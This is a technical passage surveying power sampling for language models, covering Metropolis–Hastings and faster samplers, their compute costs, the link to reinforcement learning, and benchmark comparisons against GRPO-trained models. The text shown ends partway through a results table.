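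This could help with reasoning because an early choice can commit a solution to a good or bad approach. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, illustrate this with a model asked for 2 + 2. The model plans 40% of the time and guesses otherwise. It is right 95% of the time when it plans and 55% when it guesses, so ordinary sampling is right 71% of the time. At α = 4, low-temperature sampling guesses even more often, but it is right 74% of the time because it also sharpens the final step. Power sampling shifts towards planning and is right 86% of the time.

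The example works because the most probable response is correct. Suppose instead that a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time, in six equally likely wordings, and a wrong answer 40% of the time, always in the same words. At α = 4, the wrong response gets 98% of the probability. A majority vote would favor the right answer, because it counts all six wordings together. Power sampling favors individual responses that are probable, so it is useful only if those responses tend to contain correct answers.

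### The Metropolis–Hastings sampler

It is easy to compute p(x)^α for a given response, since one pass through the network gives all the token probabilities. But Z is the sum of p(x)^α over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^3000 possible sequences of 600 tokens, which is far too many to add up.

Karan and Du avoid computing Z by using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which dates from 1953. It starts with some response x and repeatedly proposes a changed version x′. If q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x, the algorithm accepts the change with probability

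A = min{ 1, [p(x′)^α q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′ | x)] }

and otherwise keeps x. Z would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

Once the responses follow the power distribution, the rule makes moves from x to x′ as frequent as moves from x′ to x for every pair of responses, so the distribution no longer changes. The chain also converges to that distribution from any starting point if the proposals can eventually reach every response and don't return to the same one on a fixed cycle.

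For a language model, the procedure is as follows:

1. Generate the next block of B tokens at temperature 1/α. Karan and Du use B = 192 and α = 4.
2. Choose a position uniformly at random from all the text generated so far, including earlier blocks.
3. Keep everything before that position and regenerate the text from there to the end of the current block, again at temperature 1/α.
4. Accept the new version with probability A, or keep the old one.
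5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been N = 10 attempts, then move on to the next block. Stop when the response ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

With this choice of proposal, most of the acceptance ratio cancels. The probability of proposing a token is p^α divided by S, where S is the sum of p^α over the whole vocabulary at that point. The p^α terms drop out, which leaves

(product of S along the new text) / (product of S along the old text)

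S is close to 1 where the model puts nearly all the probability on one next token, and small where it spreads the probability over many. The sampler therefore tends to accept rewrites that pass through points where the probability is more concentrated.

In the two-token example, S for the second token is 1 after a, because b must follow, and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 after b. A proposed move from ba to ab has an acceptance ratio of 2, so the sampler always accepts it. It accepts the reverse move half the time. The first low-temperature draw starts with the token a 38% of the time. This rises to 44% after one attempted move, 48% after two, and 55% after ten. The power distribution also gives 55%.

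Real responses are much harder to sample than the example. A chain that started from a poor full-length response might need an enormous number of attempts to recover, so Karan and Du build the response in blocks. Each stage targets the power distribution over the text so far, which ignores what comes later. If the blocks in the example were one token long, the first stage's target would start with *a* 38% of the time, and only the second stage could correct this to 55%. The sampler therefore has to be able to revise earlier blocks.

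The sampler rarely goes back very far. For a 679-token solution whose approach is settled in the first 20 tokens, it makes 40 proposals over four blocks, and on average only about two restart early enough to change the approach. Convergence is guaranteed only as the number of proposals grows without limit, and Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that practical samplers stop far short of convergence.

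Zhou and colleagues keep the algorithm but restart it more often at positions where the model's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its next-token probabilities, has just jumped. To check that such positions matter, they regenerated the rest of MATH500 solutions 16 times from each of several points. The share of distinct final answers was 0.63 after large jumps and 0.47 after the smallest ones. They also prove that, in a simplified tree of possible solutions, the number of attempts their method needs grows with the number of real decisions, while with uniform restarts it can grow with the length of the text. The proof assumes that uncertainty rises only at real decisions and that all the choices are about equally good.

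*Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) runs one chain at a low power, which moves around freely, and another at a high power, which settles on probable responses. From time to time it proposes swapping their current texts, so the high-power chain can pick up an approach it would have been unlikely to reach by itself.

### What the sampler costs

After block k, the text is kB tokens long. A uniformly chosen restart point leaves an average of kB/2 tokens to regenerate, and the sampler does this N times per block. For a response of T tokens, with T/B blocks, the total is

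N × (B/2) × (1 + 2 + … + T/B) ≈ N × (B/2) × (T/B)² / 2 = N T² / (4B)

Ordinary sampling generates T tokens, so the power sampler generates about N T/(4B) times as many. On MATH500, Karan and Du's responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 679 tokens, which gives

10 × 679 / (4 × 192) = 8.84

This is an underestimate, because the approximation is loose when there are only a few blocks and it leaves out the first draft of each block. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) gives the fuller formula 1 + N(T/B + 1)/4, which comes to 12.3. That is still too low, because it treats 679 tokens as about three and a half blocks, while the sampler works on texts of 192, 384, 576 and finally 679 tokens. Adding up those four stages gives a multiple of about 14.5.

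The multiple also grows with response length, and by the simple formula, a 3,072-token response takes 40 times as much compute as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du compare the 8.84-fold increase with the compute needed for one pass of GRPO training over an equally large set of problems, with eight responses to each. But training happens only once, while the sampler has to do this work for every new question.

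Waiting time depends on more than the number of tokens generated. A graphics processor can extend many texts at once, but Metropolis–Hastings has to finish each attempt before starting the next, because the result determines which text to modify. Across four models and four test sets, Azizi and colleagues found that it took 10 to 43 times as long as ordinary sampling. Most later work has therefore aimed to reduce the waiting time.

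### Scalable Power Sampling: looking ahead with rollouts

Ji and colleagues remove the repeated rewriting altogether. They show that the power distribution's probability for the next token is proportional to

p(token | text so far)^α × ζ(token)

The first factor is the token's weight under ordinary low-temperature sampling. The second, ζ, is a look-ahead factor, the sum of p(continuation)^α over everything that could follow the token. In the two-token example, ζ is 1 for a and 0.5 for b. The weights are 0.44² × 1 = 0.194 for a and 0.56² × 0.5 = 0.157 for b, which again give a 55% chance of starting with a. Nothing follows the last token, so power sampling and low-temperature sampling agree there.

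The sum in ζ, like Z, is impossible to compute, but it can be estimated. It equals the average of p(continuation)^(α−1) over continuations that the model generates by ordinary sampling, known as rollouts. For each block, the sampler takes the eight most probable candidates, generates eight rollouts for each, uses them to estimate ζ, and then chooses among the candidates. It can cut the rollouts short to save computation.

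Each estimate of ζ is correct on average, but the final probabilities are ratios of these estimates, and a ratio of noisy averages is biased. Ji and colleagues reduce this bias with the jackknife, a standard statistical correction that recomputes the result leaving out one rollout at a time. With M rollouts, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/M² instead of 1/M.

The correction can't supply information that the rollouts don't contain. At α = 4, each rollout's probability is cubed, so a rollout that is e^10 (about 22,000) times as probable as another contributes about 10 trillion times as much to the average. Talwar and colleagues point out that real rollouts can differ by much more than this, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the most probable one. The procedure then amounts to choosing the candidate with the most probable rollout, which is closer to a search than to random sampling.

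Ji and colleagues report 0.22 minutes per MATH500 problem with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 2.5 minutes for Metropolis–Hastings. Azizi and colleagues cite the method as taking 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary sampling.

### Power-SMC: a weighted population

Power-SMC generates 64 partial responses in parallel, each with a weight. SMC stands for sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods for tracking a distribution as it changes, here as the text gets longer. Each partial response grows one token at a time at temperature 1/α, and at every step the sampler multiplies its weight by p^α divided by the probability of drawing that token. The result is S, the same sum that determines acceptance in Metropolis–Hastings.

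In the two-token example, the 38% of the population that starts with a has a final relative weight of 1, and the 62% that starts with b has a final relative weight of 0.5. The weighted share of a is 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.62 × 0.5), or 55%. The weights provide the correction that Metropolis–Hastings makes through repeated rewriting.

Azizi and colleagues prove that temperature 1/α is the best choice for this scheme. Of all the ways to draw the next token using only the text so far, it is the only one that gives the same weight update whichever token is drawn. The weights still become unequal because the model's uncertainty at each step varies from text to text.

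If a few texts carry almost all the weight, the rest of the population contributes little. To measure this, the sampler scales the weights to add up to 1 and computes the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. For example, four texts with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 are equivalent to about 1.9 equally weighted texts. Every 64 tokens, if the effective sample size is below half the population size, the sampler duplicates heavily weighted texts, drops lightly weighted ones and resets the weights. At the end it draws one response in proportion to the final weights.

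Sharpening at full strength from the first token makes the weights diverge quickly. With α = 4, the effective size had fallen to 14.5 out of 64 by the first check. Azizi and colleagues therefore raise α gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens, which kept the effective size at 27.5. They adjust the weights at each increase so that the final target is still the power distribution at α = 4.

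The method took 0.8 to 3.3 times as long as ordinary sampling. Multiples below 1 probably reflect shorter responses, since the algorithm itself does more work at every step. It generates about 64 tokens for every token of output, but limits the added time by using the processor's spare capacity. A busy server that already handles many users' requests at once would have less spare capacity, so the method would presumably add more time there.

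### Entropy-Guided Power Sampling: spending effort where the model is unsure

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, return to Metropolis–Hastings and try to avoid rewriting text that would come out the same anyway. Most tokens in a solution are nearly certain given what precedes them, and the uncertain ones tend to occur in clusters. Their sampler makes three changes:

- It skips the rewriting stage for any block in which no token's entropy exceeds a threshold.
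- In the remaining blocks, it restarts at or just before uncertain tokens, with a higher chance where the entropy is higher.
- At each attempt it generates five alternative continuations in parallel, picks one according to its weight, and then decides whether to accept it.

One version can restart anywhere in the text. The other restarts only within the current block, so the compute it needs grows in proportion to the response's length instead of its square.

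The sampler only approximates the power distribution, even with unlimited attempts. If restart points depend on the text, the chance of choosing a given point can change after the rewrite, and the acceptance ratio needs an extra factor to compensate. Zhou and colleagues include this factor, but Guo and colleagues leave it out. To check the effect of the omission, Guo and colleagues compared the likelihoods of their responses with those from the original sampler. The current-block version's likelihoods were statistically indistinguishable from the original's, while the whole-text version produced more probable responses. These results are reassuring about leaving out the factor, but they don't show that either sampler reaches the power distribution.

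These figures are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. Each speed is relative to Metropolis–Hastings as measured in the same paper, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Sampler | Tokens generated per token of output | Speed relative to Metropolis–Hastings |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings | 9 to 14, depending on the formula | 1 |
| Scalable Power Sampling | Not reported | 11 times as fast |
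| Power-SMC | About 64 | 12 times as fast |
| Entropy-Guided, current block | 9 to 27 | 3.5 to 8.5 times as fast |
| Entropy-Guided, whole text | 20 to 89 | 1.1 to 4.5 times as fast |

Most of the faster samplers generate more tokens than the one they replace, but they finish sooner because they generate them in parallel. A tenfold speedup therefore doesn't mean a tenth of the computation, which matters in any comparison with simpler methods given the same amount of computation.

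### From α = 1 to infinity, and the link to reinforcement learning

At α = 1, the power distribution is the model's own distribution. As α grows, probability concentrates on the most probable responses, and in the limit only the most probable one remains (or several, if they tie). In that limit, Metropolis–Hastings with a fixed proposal becomes hill climbing, accepting any rewrite that raises the probability and rejecting any that lowers it. Karan and Du caution that the most probable response doesn't necessarily have the best reasoning, and they chose α = 4 by experiment.

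Reinforcement learning can lead to the same distribution. A common objective is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

E[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ p)

Here π is the distribution being trained, r(x) is the reward for response x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is proportional to p(x) exp(r(x)/β). If the reward is the log-probability that the starting model gives the response, then exp(log p(x)/β) = p(x)^(1/β), and the solution is

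π(x) ∝ p(x)^(1 + 1/β)

This is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) noted this in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, before Karan and Du proposed sampling from the distribution. A penalty of β = 1/3 corresponds to α = 4. A very strong penalty keeps the model near α = 1, and α goes to infinity as the penalty approaches zero.

The equivalence depends on the reward. With the usual right-or-wrong reward and β = 1/3, the best solution makes every correct response about 20 times as probable relative to every wrong one. A model that was right 10% of the time would then be right 69% of the time, and the correct responses would keep their probabilities relative to one another. Power sampling doesn't use any information about correctness, so it could raise or lower the 10%, depending on whether the correct responses are among the more probable ones.

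There is some evidence that a response's correctness and its probability under the model go together. Karan and Du measured how probable different responses to MATH500 were under the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Responses from its GRPO-trained version clustered at the very top of the range, more tightly than those from power sampling, so training on correctness had led the model towards responses that were already likely under the original model. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens a model, but a correlation in one model on familiar mathematics can't establish it.

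Talwar and colleagues use the equivalence in the other direction. They train a small set of additional weights with the log-probability reward, so that the model itself learns to approximate the power distribution. They start from sampling at temperature 1/α, so training only has to learn the look-ahead factor. The model is no longer frozen, but the experiment separates two questions that tests of the samplers combine: whether the power distribution is a good target, and whether a given sampler reaches it.

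### Sharpening as self-improvement

Several experiments had found that models could improve by training on their own outputs, with no outside feedback. Huang and colleagues developed their theory to explain how this could happen, given that processing a model's outputs can't create information that the model didn't have.

They answer that the obstacle is computational. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method can do it efficiently for every model. A model can therefore assign good responses higher probabilities than other individual responses, yet rarely produce them in ordinary sampling. They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards responses that score highly on a measure of its own certainty. They analyze the simplest such measure, log-probability.

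The theory also bounds how much sampling this requires. Suppose an algorithm can only draw responses from the model and look up their probabilities. If the most probable response has probability 1/1,000, the algorithm will need about 1,000 draws to find it. Huang and colleagues call the average of this number over all prompts the coverage coefficient, and they prove that, in the hardest cases, the number of draws must grow in proportion to it. The coefficient can be extremely large for long responses, because each one is improbable. Huang and colleagues therefore also analyze the weaker goal of finding any response whose log-probability is close to the maximum.

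Best-of-N with log-probability as the score is the most direct way to sharpen without training. Huang and colleagues also study training the model on the responses that Best-of-N selects, so that the search is done once and later questions take less compute to answer. The training can be imperfect because greedy decoding is certain to find any single response that has more than half of the total probability. At every step, the next token of that response must also have a probability above one half.

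The theory concerns how to reach probable responses and assumes that they are good. Huang and colleagues tested that assumption on MATH problems with Phi-3.5-Mini, a small instruction-tuned model, and found that the model's correct responses were noticeably more probable than its incorrect ones.

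## Whether sharpened sampling matches reinforcement learning

The argument that sampling can replace reinforcement learning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model's likely responses even likelier.
2. The responses that a base model finds likelier are more often correct.
3. Practical samplers come close to drawing from the power distribution.
4. Sampling from the frozen base model can therefore match the RL model.

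Karan and Du tested the conclusion directly by comparing scores. If their scores hold up, a false premise would only mean that sampling works for some other reason, so this section starts with the scores.

### Karan and Du's scores

Karan and Du compared three ways of sampling from three frozen models against GRPO-trained versions of the same models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model that specializes in mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B is a general base model, and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct is a smaller instruction-tuned model. GRPO used the MATH training problems, so MATH500 tests the RL models on problems similar to those they trained on, while the other test sets measure how well that training transfers. Every method produced one response per problem. The scores are percentages, and "low temperature" means 0.25.

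| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.6 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.1 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.9 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.1 |
| | Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
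| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.6 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.8 |
| | Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.2 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.7 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.7 |

Most of the improvement on MATH500 comes from low temperature, which needs no extra compute. It raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 69.0%, which is 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gains over ordinary sampling. Power sampling adds the other 5.8 points, and GRPO scores 3.7 points higher still. For Qwen2.5-7B, low temperature accounts for 13.0 of 20.8 points, and GRPO scores 3.4 points higher than power sampling. Power sampling comes close to GRPO on both models, but its 25-point gain over ordinary sampling overstates what the power distribution itself contributes.

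On HumanEval, power sampling beats GRPO for all three models. But the GRPO models were trained only on mathematics, so this result doesn't show how sampling compares with reinforcement learning on programming. Phi's GRPO run also seems to have failed, since the model gained 0.6 points on mathematics and lost almost 8 on HumanEval. On AlpacaEval, power sampling beats GRPO by a point or less for each model, and low-temperature sampling beats both for Phi.

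Some of the HumanEval baselines look too low as well. Karan and Du report the same ordinary-sampling score for both Qwen models on HumanEval, and again on GPQA, which would be an unlikely coincidence. On HumanEval, Azizi and colleagues measured 64.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, almost twice Karan and Du's figure, and 51.8% for Phi, compared with Karan and Du's 21.3%. In Azizi and colleagues' runs, the Metropolis–Hastings sampler beat low-temperature sampling by 4.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval, compared with 9.8 points in Karan and Du's.

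With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, power sampling had a higher pass@k than GRPO for every k greater than 1, an advantage that single-response scores don't measure. GRPO's curve flattened as k grew, while power sampling's stayed above the base model's curve until it met that curve at large k.

The faster samplers give similar results. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
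|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings (Karan and Du) | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Scalable Power Sampling | 75.8 | 60.4 | 37.4 |
| Power-SMC | 76.1 | 64.0 | 33.3 |
| Entropy-Guided Power Sampling | 75.8 | 62.2 | 42.4 |
| GRPO (Karan and Du) | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Azizi and colleagues report that Power-SMC matched or beat Metropolis–Hastings in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test set. Guo and colleagues report the best or joint-best accuracy in five of nine. On MATH500, the four samplers' scores are within 1.3 points (six or seven problems) of one another, and all are below GRPO's. The GPQA scores vary more, but the highest and lowest differ by only 18 questions.

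### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen?

The main evidence that it does is the crossover that Yue and colleagues found, with RL models ahead on single responses and their starting models ahead at large k. Some of their other measurements also support this. On AIME24, the base model solved nearly every problem that the RL model solved. On Minerva, another mathematics test, training increased both the number of problems that the model solved almost every time and the number that it never solved. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

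As a control, they also tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the written solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. It stayed well above the base model along the whole pass@k curve, so pass@k can detect new ability a model has acquired.

The variety lost in RL training explains only part of the base model's lead in pass@k at large k. Large-k comparisons may put a consistent model at a disadvantage, because an RL model that keeps using one approach will repeat its mistakes, while a base model's more varied samples eventually include a different approach. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the RL model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's. The RL model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

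Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) offer a better version of this reply in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base with its RL version on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. The RL model led by 8 to 10 points up to k = 64, and the base model caught up only at k = 256, solving 61.6% against the RL model's 61.4%. A hybrid that sampled from the base model but took the RL model's token at about 4% of positions solved 67.5% at k = 256. That is clearly more than the RL model, though the lead over the base model could be due to chance. Training had evidently taught the RL model some useful choices that don't show up in its own pass@k. Zhang and colleagues add that this doesn't prove the base model could never have made those choices itself.

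The training runs may also have been too short. *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger runs would overtake the base model. Their falling pass@256 suggests they would not, but that result comes from one setup.

Even if we accept all of Yue and colleagues' evidence, it isn't quite enough to support the argument. It shows that reinforcement learning shifts probability among responses that the base model can already produce, but power sampling relies on the shift being towards responses that were already *likely* under the base model. Reinforcement learning could instead make correct responses common that were rare under the base model, and a sampler that uses only the base model's probabilities would have no way to pick those out.

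Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text's tokens, for 16 responses from each model to two AIME24 problems. The base model's perplexity on the RL model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for its own responses, so the RL model's responses were likely under the base model. Karan and Du's likelihood measurements on MATH500 agree and cover far more problems.

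But both measurements average over tokens, whereas the power distribution uses the total probability of a response. Suppose two responses, one of 600 tokens and the other of 1,200, both have an average token probability of 0.9. Their perplexities are equal, yet the longer one is about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁸ times as probable, and sharpening with α = 4 raises that ratio to the fourth power. The difference between average and total probability hardly mattered in Karan and Du's experiment, where GRPO responses averaged 671 tokens and ordinary ones 600. It matters a great deal for Zhang and colleagues' RL model, because sharpening by total probability disfavors long responses and that model's AIME responses averaged 6,504 tokens, twice the base model's 3,248.

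Other evidence also suggests that post-training already provides the sharpening that low temperature can offer. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) lowered the temperature to 0.25 on several models. Three Qwen base models gained between 13 and 20 points on MATH500, while the RL version of DeepSeekMath stayed at 47.12%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also gained only 0.6 points, so the effect isn't specific to training on checkable answers.

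### Are likelier responses more often correct?

Guo and colleagues pooled responses from MATH500, HumanEval and GPQA and found that the incorrect ones tended to have higher total entropy, meaning that the model's predictions were less certain as it generated them.

However, pooling responses from different problems can produce a strong correlation even if the likelier responses to any one problem are no better than the others. This would happen if the model gave high-probability, correct responses to easy problems and low-probability, wrong responses to hard ones. Power sampling chooses among responses to the same problem, so only the correlation within problems can help it.

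The simplest way to test that is to draw several responses to each problem and return the most likely one. Talwar and colleagues did this by sampling responses at temperature 0.25 and scoring them by either total log-probability or average log-probability per token. They also ran Power-SMC and two other methods, explained later in this section. Each cell gives the MATH500 score followed by the GPQA Diamond score.

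| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
| Likeliest response by total | 62.6 / 32.2 | 75.9 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.6 |
| Likeliest response by average | 67.2 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.7 |
| Repeated selection while writing | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
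| Training towards the power distribution | collapsed | 78.4 / 41.0 | 43.6 / 29.2 |

For the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, choosing by total probability was no better on MATH500 than taking a single response, while choosing by average probability per token gained 4.1 points. This is probably because the total favors short responses, whether or not they are right, and the average removes that preference. So the premise holds reasonably well for likelihood per token, but poorly for total probability, which is what the power distribution uses. On GPQA, neither method changed the score by much more than a point.

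Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues were more pessimistic about finished responses. They ran a Power-SMC sampler on MATH500 and checked whether correct candidates received more weight than incorrect ones. In all 11 measurements, the share of weight on correct candidates was within half a percentage point of the share of candidates that were correct. They infer that the model's probabilities help only while a response is being written.

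This result doesn't prove that finished responses can't be ranked, because the sampler had already discarded most of the alternatives by that stage. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 78.9% of the surviving candidates were correct, and at least one was correct on 82.4% of problems, so even a perfect ranking could have gained only 3.5 points.

### Do the samplers reach the power distribution?

Talwar and colleagues argue that at realistic budgets, all of these methods turn into searches for likely text instead of sampling from the power distribution. In Power-SMC, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens of each reset, and by the end the 64 candidates had only six distinct beginnings. This matters because the power distribution differs from low-temperature sampling in how it weights early choices, and very few early choices remained long enough to be compared.

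If a sampler follows the power distribution, its responses should also become more likely as α rises. Talwar and colleagues plotted this for one MATH500 problem, and Power-SMC's responses stayed in almost the same narrow band of likelihood at α = 1.5, 2 and 4. They also ran Metropolis–Hastings chains of 400 steps and found that at higher values of α the chains stopped exploring and accepted few rewrites except those with higher likelihood.

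This suggests another explanation for two of Karan and Du's findings. Accuracy on MATH500 barely changed once α reached 2, which they took as a sign that the method is robust. Accuracy also stopped improving after about ten rewriting attempts per block, which could look like convergence. A search that keeps the likeliest text it finds and then gets stuck would produce both results.

To see how much of the gain such a search could explain, Talwar and colleagues built a deliberately crude one. It generates 16 low-temperature responses in parallel, and every 64 tokens it replaces the rest with copies of the four most likely. It uses no importance weights and isn't designed to follow the power distribution. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.0%, against 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low-temperature sampling, recovering about nine-tenths of Power-SMC's gain. It tied with Power-SMC on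 the instruction-tuned Qwen model and recovered about four-fifths of the gain on Phi.

On GPQA, however, the crude search scored 2 to 3 points below plain low-temperature sampling on all three models, while Power-SMC stayed within 1.5 points of that baseline. The weighting may therefore help, or at least prevent some harm. Talwar and colleagues' conclusion fits their mathematics results better than their science results.

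The crude search also helps explain why choosing among finished responses by total probability failed. Every 64 tokens, it compares texts of the same length, except those that have already ended, so the total and the average give the same ranking. The practical samplers make many similar comparisons as they work through a response, which probably protects them from much of the power distribution's preference for short text.

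The algorithms may still be correct despite these results. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues' version converged as it should on a tiny model, for which they could list every response and compute the power distribution exactly. With 4, 16 and 64 candidates, the distance between the sampler's output and the target (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.166, 0.095 and 0.065. The trouble comes with real solutions, which run to hundreds or thousands of tokens.

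### Training a model towards the target

When Talwar and colleagues trained models towards the power distribution instead of relying on a sampler, the results depended heavily on the model. The instruction-tuned Qwen model scored 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, higher than with any other method. Phi scored lower on MATH500 than it did with Power-SMC. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up giving responses too short to be useful, and they report no score for it.

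The collapse follows from the definition of the power distribution. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of ending its response immediately, and otherwise writes one of a huge number of equally likely 600-token solutions, each with probability 3.5 × 10⁻²⁸. At α = 4, the empty response has a weight of 10⁻²⁴, and all the solutions together have a weight of about 4 × 10⁻⁸³, so an exact sampler would return the empty response essentially every time. Instruction-tuned models are much less likely to give very short responses because they have learned to write ones of a sensible length. Neither of the two instruction-tuned models that Talwar and colleagues trained collapsed.

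Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues seem to report the opposite. In their method, on-policy power distillation, the model being trained generates 16 candidates for each question, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them. The model being trained then learns most from the candidates with the highest weights. Training uses no reference answers. At ordinary temperature, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 50.3% to 73.3% on MATH500 and from 59.3% to 86.5% on GSM8K, and the base models did not collapse.

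The two setups differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Talwar and colleagues | Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-8B-Base, Qwen3-14B-Base |
| Responses generated in a full training run | 256,000 | 9,600 |
| Advantage from stopping early | Left in | Removed |
| Span over which training compares responses | From each token to the end | Blocks of 64 tokens |

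How a sampler treats candidates that finish early is probably decisive. In an uncorrected sampler, a finished candidate keeps its weight while the others lose theirs with every token. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reduce each finished candidate's weight by the average loss of the unfinished ones. In a test where all candidates should have had equal weight, the uncorrected version favored responses that were 26 tokens shorter than average, and the correction removed the difference.

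That repair is sensible, but it removes the advantage that the power distribution gives to stopping early, so the method no longer targets that distribution. Scoring the training text in separate blocks moves the method further from it, because an early choice gets no credit for making much later text more predictable.

The trained models also stopped well short of full sharpening. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues estimated how much training had sharpened the model's token probabilities relative to the original. With a target of α = 4, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an exponent of about 2. The estimate was too noisy to use on the larger models. The two papers are therefore compatible, because partial sharpening with a correction for length can help a base model, while closely pursuing the uncorrected target can ruin it. Talwar and colleagues found a hint of this in their own data,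 where training at α = 1.5 raised the instruction-tuned Qwen model's pass@k at large k and stronger sharpening lowered it.

The gains from distillation are also smaller than they first appear, because low temperature already provides many of them. These are MATH500 scores, with low temperature again meaning 0.25:

| Model | Untrained, ordinary | Untrained, low temperature | Trained, ordinary | Trained, low temperature |
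|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.3 | 70.1 | 73.3 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 65.5 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 65.5 | 82.0 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| DeepSeekMath, RL version | 47.1 | 47.1 | 51.5 | 49.9 |

For Qwen3-8B-Base, training added 12.8 points at ordinary temperature, but lowering the temperature of the untrained model added 13.0. With both versions at low temperature, the trained one scored 2.5 points higher. Only Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained much more than that from training, and Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues warn that this model improves under many kinds of training, including training with rewards unrelated to correctness.

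They also trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO for the same number of steps and responses. Distillation scored higher on both MATH500 (78.3% against 74.5%) and AIME (14.2% against 8.8%). But the GRPO run was tiny, and its MATH500 score is below what the base model achieves at low temperature, so this comparison doesn't show how distillation compares with full-scale reinforcement learning.

In another test, they applied distillation to a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had already been trained with GRPO, and MATH500 accuracy rose from 64.0% to 73.3%. They conclude that the two methods complement each other. But distillation alone also reached 73.3% on MATH500, and on GSM8K it reached 86.5%, compared with 79.4% for the combination. The combination did better only on AIME, where it scored 12.9% against 10.8% for either method alone. On the two easier tests, adding GRPO gave no improvement over distillation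 alone, which is what we would expect if both methods were doing much the same thing.

### A test against stronger RL models

Zhang and colleagues ran the most demanding comparison. They used GRPO to train the base models Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B on DAPO-Math-17k, a collection of mathematics problems, after removing duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems. They kept the version of each RL model that was most accurate on held-out training data. Power sampling used the Metropolis–Hastings method with α = 4, and every method was limited to 8,192 output tokens. The standard sampling baseline used temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, so it was already somewhat sharpened.

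| Test set | Base model | Greedy | Standard sampling | Power sampling | RL model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| AIME24 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME25 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
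| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

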